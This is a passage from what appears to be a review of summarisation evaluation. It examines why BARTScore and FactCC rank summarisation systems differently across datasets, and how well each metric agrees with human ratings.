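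BARTScore ranks BART first on TL;DR, which fits its known preference for text by related models. The TL;DR results also fit a preference for summaries that resemble the references, since ROUGE-L was 25.8 for BART and 26.8 for GPT-J but under 16 for the two prompted models. Neither preference can explain the XSum results, where BARTScore ranks BART last and orders the four models in exactly the reverse of their ROUGE-L scores.

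The metrics can also rank models from a single family differently. Choi and colleagues compared six versions of GPT-J on TL;DR. The version fine-tuned only on its own beam-search summaries came first on FactCC, with 76.6, and last on BARTScore, with −1.39. The two metrics rank six of the 15 pairs of versions in opposite order, and five of those pairs include this version. Its response ratio was only 66.8%, which probably means that it often failed to produce a summary, so its averages may cover fewer posts. But with a different decoding method, its response ratio was 99.6%, and it still came first on FactCC and placed fifth on BARTScore.

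The kind of text is a more promising explanation for the TL;DR results. FactCC was trained on news articles, and it disagrees with BARTScore on the order of far more pairs of systems for Reddit posts than for news. In the results of Ye and colleagues, the fine-tuned GPT-J scores only 30.9 on TL;DR with FactCC but 89.6 with AlignScore. FactCC may therefore be rejecting many faithful summaries because their style differs from that of its training data. *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) similarly reports that the released FactCC couldn't make usable predictions for dialogues.

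Even so, the kind of text can't be the whole explanation. In the 2024 paper, FactCC gave what were probably the same GPT-J summaries a score of 64.2, so much of the gap with AlignScore must come from the set-up. BARTScore's default checkpoint was also trained on news, so its scores for Reddit posts could be unreliable too. And the reversals involving FASUM occurred on news articles.

BARTScore also differs from FactCC in averaging over tokens, and a rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In a 30-token summary, a wrong name with a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.5 lowers BARTScore by 0.13. If one system's share of summaries with such an error is 30 percentage points higher than another's, its mean BARTScore would be only 0.04 lower, but its FactCC pass rate would be about 14 points lower at the error rates from the 503-claim test. A small difference in wording could easily outweigh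 the BARTScore gap.

The same arithmetic suggests that errors don't explain why BARTScore ranks BART above LLaMA on TL;DR. LLaMA would have to make two or three more such errors per summary than BART to produce the gap of 0.33. Wording is a more likely cause. The calculation uses invented probabilities, though, and the scores in that study are so low that the real effect of a wrong name could be quite different.

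BARTScore++ was an attempt to give errors more weight. Lu and colleagues report that, on faithfulness data, it significantly outperformed the other metrics they tested. They scored single texts, not whole systems, so their results don't show whether averaging causes the reversals.

Summary length could also affect the rankings, since one error lowers BARTScore less in a longer summary but can still change FactCC's label. Ye and colleagues report the length of the reference summaries but not of the models' summaries, so the effect of length on their rankings is unknown. All their summaries were meant to be one sentence long, which limits differences in length but doesn't remove them.

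For longer summaries, the type of error could also produce reversals. Koh and colleagues found BARTScore better than FactCC at detecting wrong links between sentences. They also found that systems that read important sentences picked from across a document made more of these errors than systems that read its opening part, probably because the picked sentences were less coherent. The first kind of system should therefore lose more on BARTScore than on FactCC, but the study doesn't test this because it measures agreement on single summaries. Linking errors can't explain the reversals on XSum and TL;DR, where summaries have one sentence.

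### System rankings with human ratings

When the two metrics disagree, human ratings of whole systems could show which is right, but few studies have both such ratings and scores from both metrics. *DialSummEval* (Gao and Wan, 2022) is an exception. It covers 14 sources of summaries for 100 chat conversations: nine pre-trained systems, two older neural systems, two simple methods that copy three utterances, and the human-written references. Three students rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

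The table shows Pearson correlations with these ratings, both across system averages and across summaries of the same conversation. BARTScore is computed in the source-to-summary direction, and FactCC is the share of sentences that pass.

| Human rating | BARTScore, systems | FactCC, systems | BARTScore, summaries | FactCC, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
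| Relevance | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Fluency | 0.24 | −0.23 | 0.15 | −0.09 |
| Coherence | 0.09 | −0.29 | 0.08 | −0.09 |

BARTScore correlates more strongly with the consistency ratings than FactCC does at both levels. With only 14 systems, though, the difference between correlations of 0.62 and 0.46 is weak evidence that BARTScore does better. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.87 for BARTScore and from −0.09 to 0.80 for FactCC, so only BARTScore's correlation is significantly above zero.

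The choice of systems probably makes both metrics look better. Average consistency ranges from 1.57 for an older neural system to 4.39 for copying the three longest utterances, so a metric can do fairly well by giving copied text high scores and the two weakest systems low ones. The nine pre-trained systems are much closer together, between 3.31 and 3.94, and Gao and Wan don't report correlations for that group alone. They also don't list each system's metric scores, so their results can't show which metric ranked any particular pair correctly.

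Across these systems, BARTScore's correlation with the human ratings of coherence was only 0.09, although Ye and colleagues treat it as a measure of coherence. For single summaries in SummEval, however, Herserant and Guigue found that BARTScore correlated more strongly with coherence (0.45) than with consistency (0.24). It may track coherence in news summaries but not in chat summaries. Relevance is even harder to separate from faithfulness, because the average human ratings for relevance and consistency had a correlation of 0.99 across the 14 systems. A metric that tracked either one would appear to track both.

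Human ratings can also be too poor to show which metric ranks the systems correctly. Gao and Wan first used crowd workers, whose average consistency ratings for the 14 systems all fell between 3.21 and 3.40. They discarded these ratings because the workers scored the references and the copied summaries no higher than the weak systems' output. They then recruited the students and checked each student's first 140 ratings before letting that student continue.

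For news, Durmus and colleagues test FactCC most directly against human rankings of systems. Across 16 CNN/DM summarisers, FactCC orders 79% of all pairs as people do. Among the abstractive and faithful systems, which someone choosing a good summariser would most need to compare, it agrees with people on 38% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The study has no equivalent figure for BARTScore, so it doesn't show whether BARTScore would rank these systems better.
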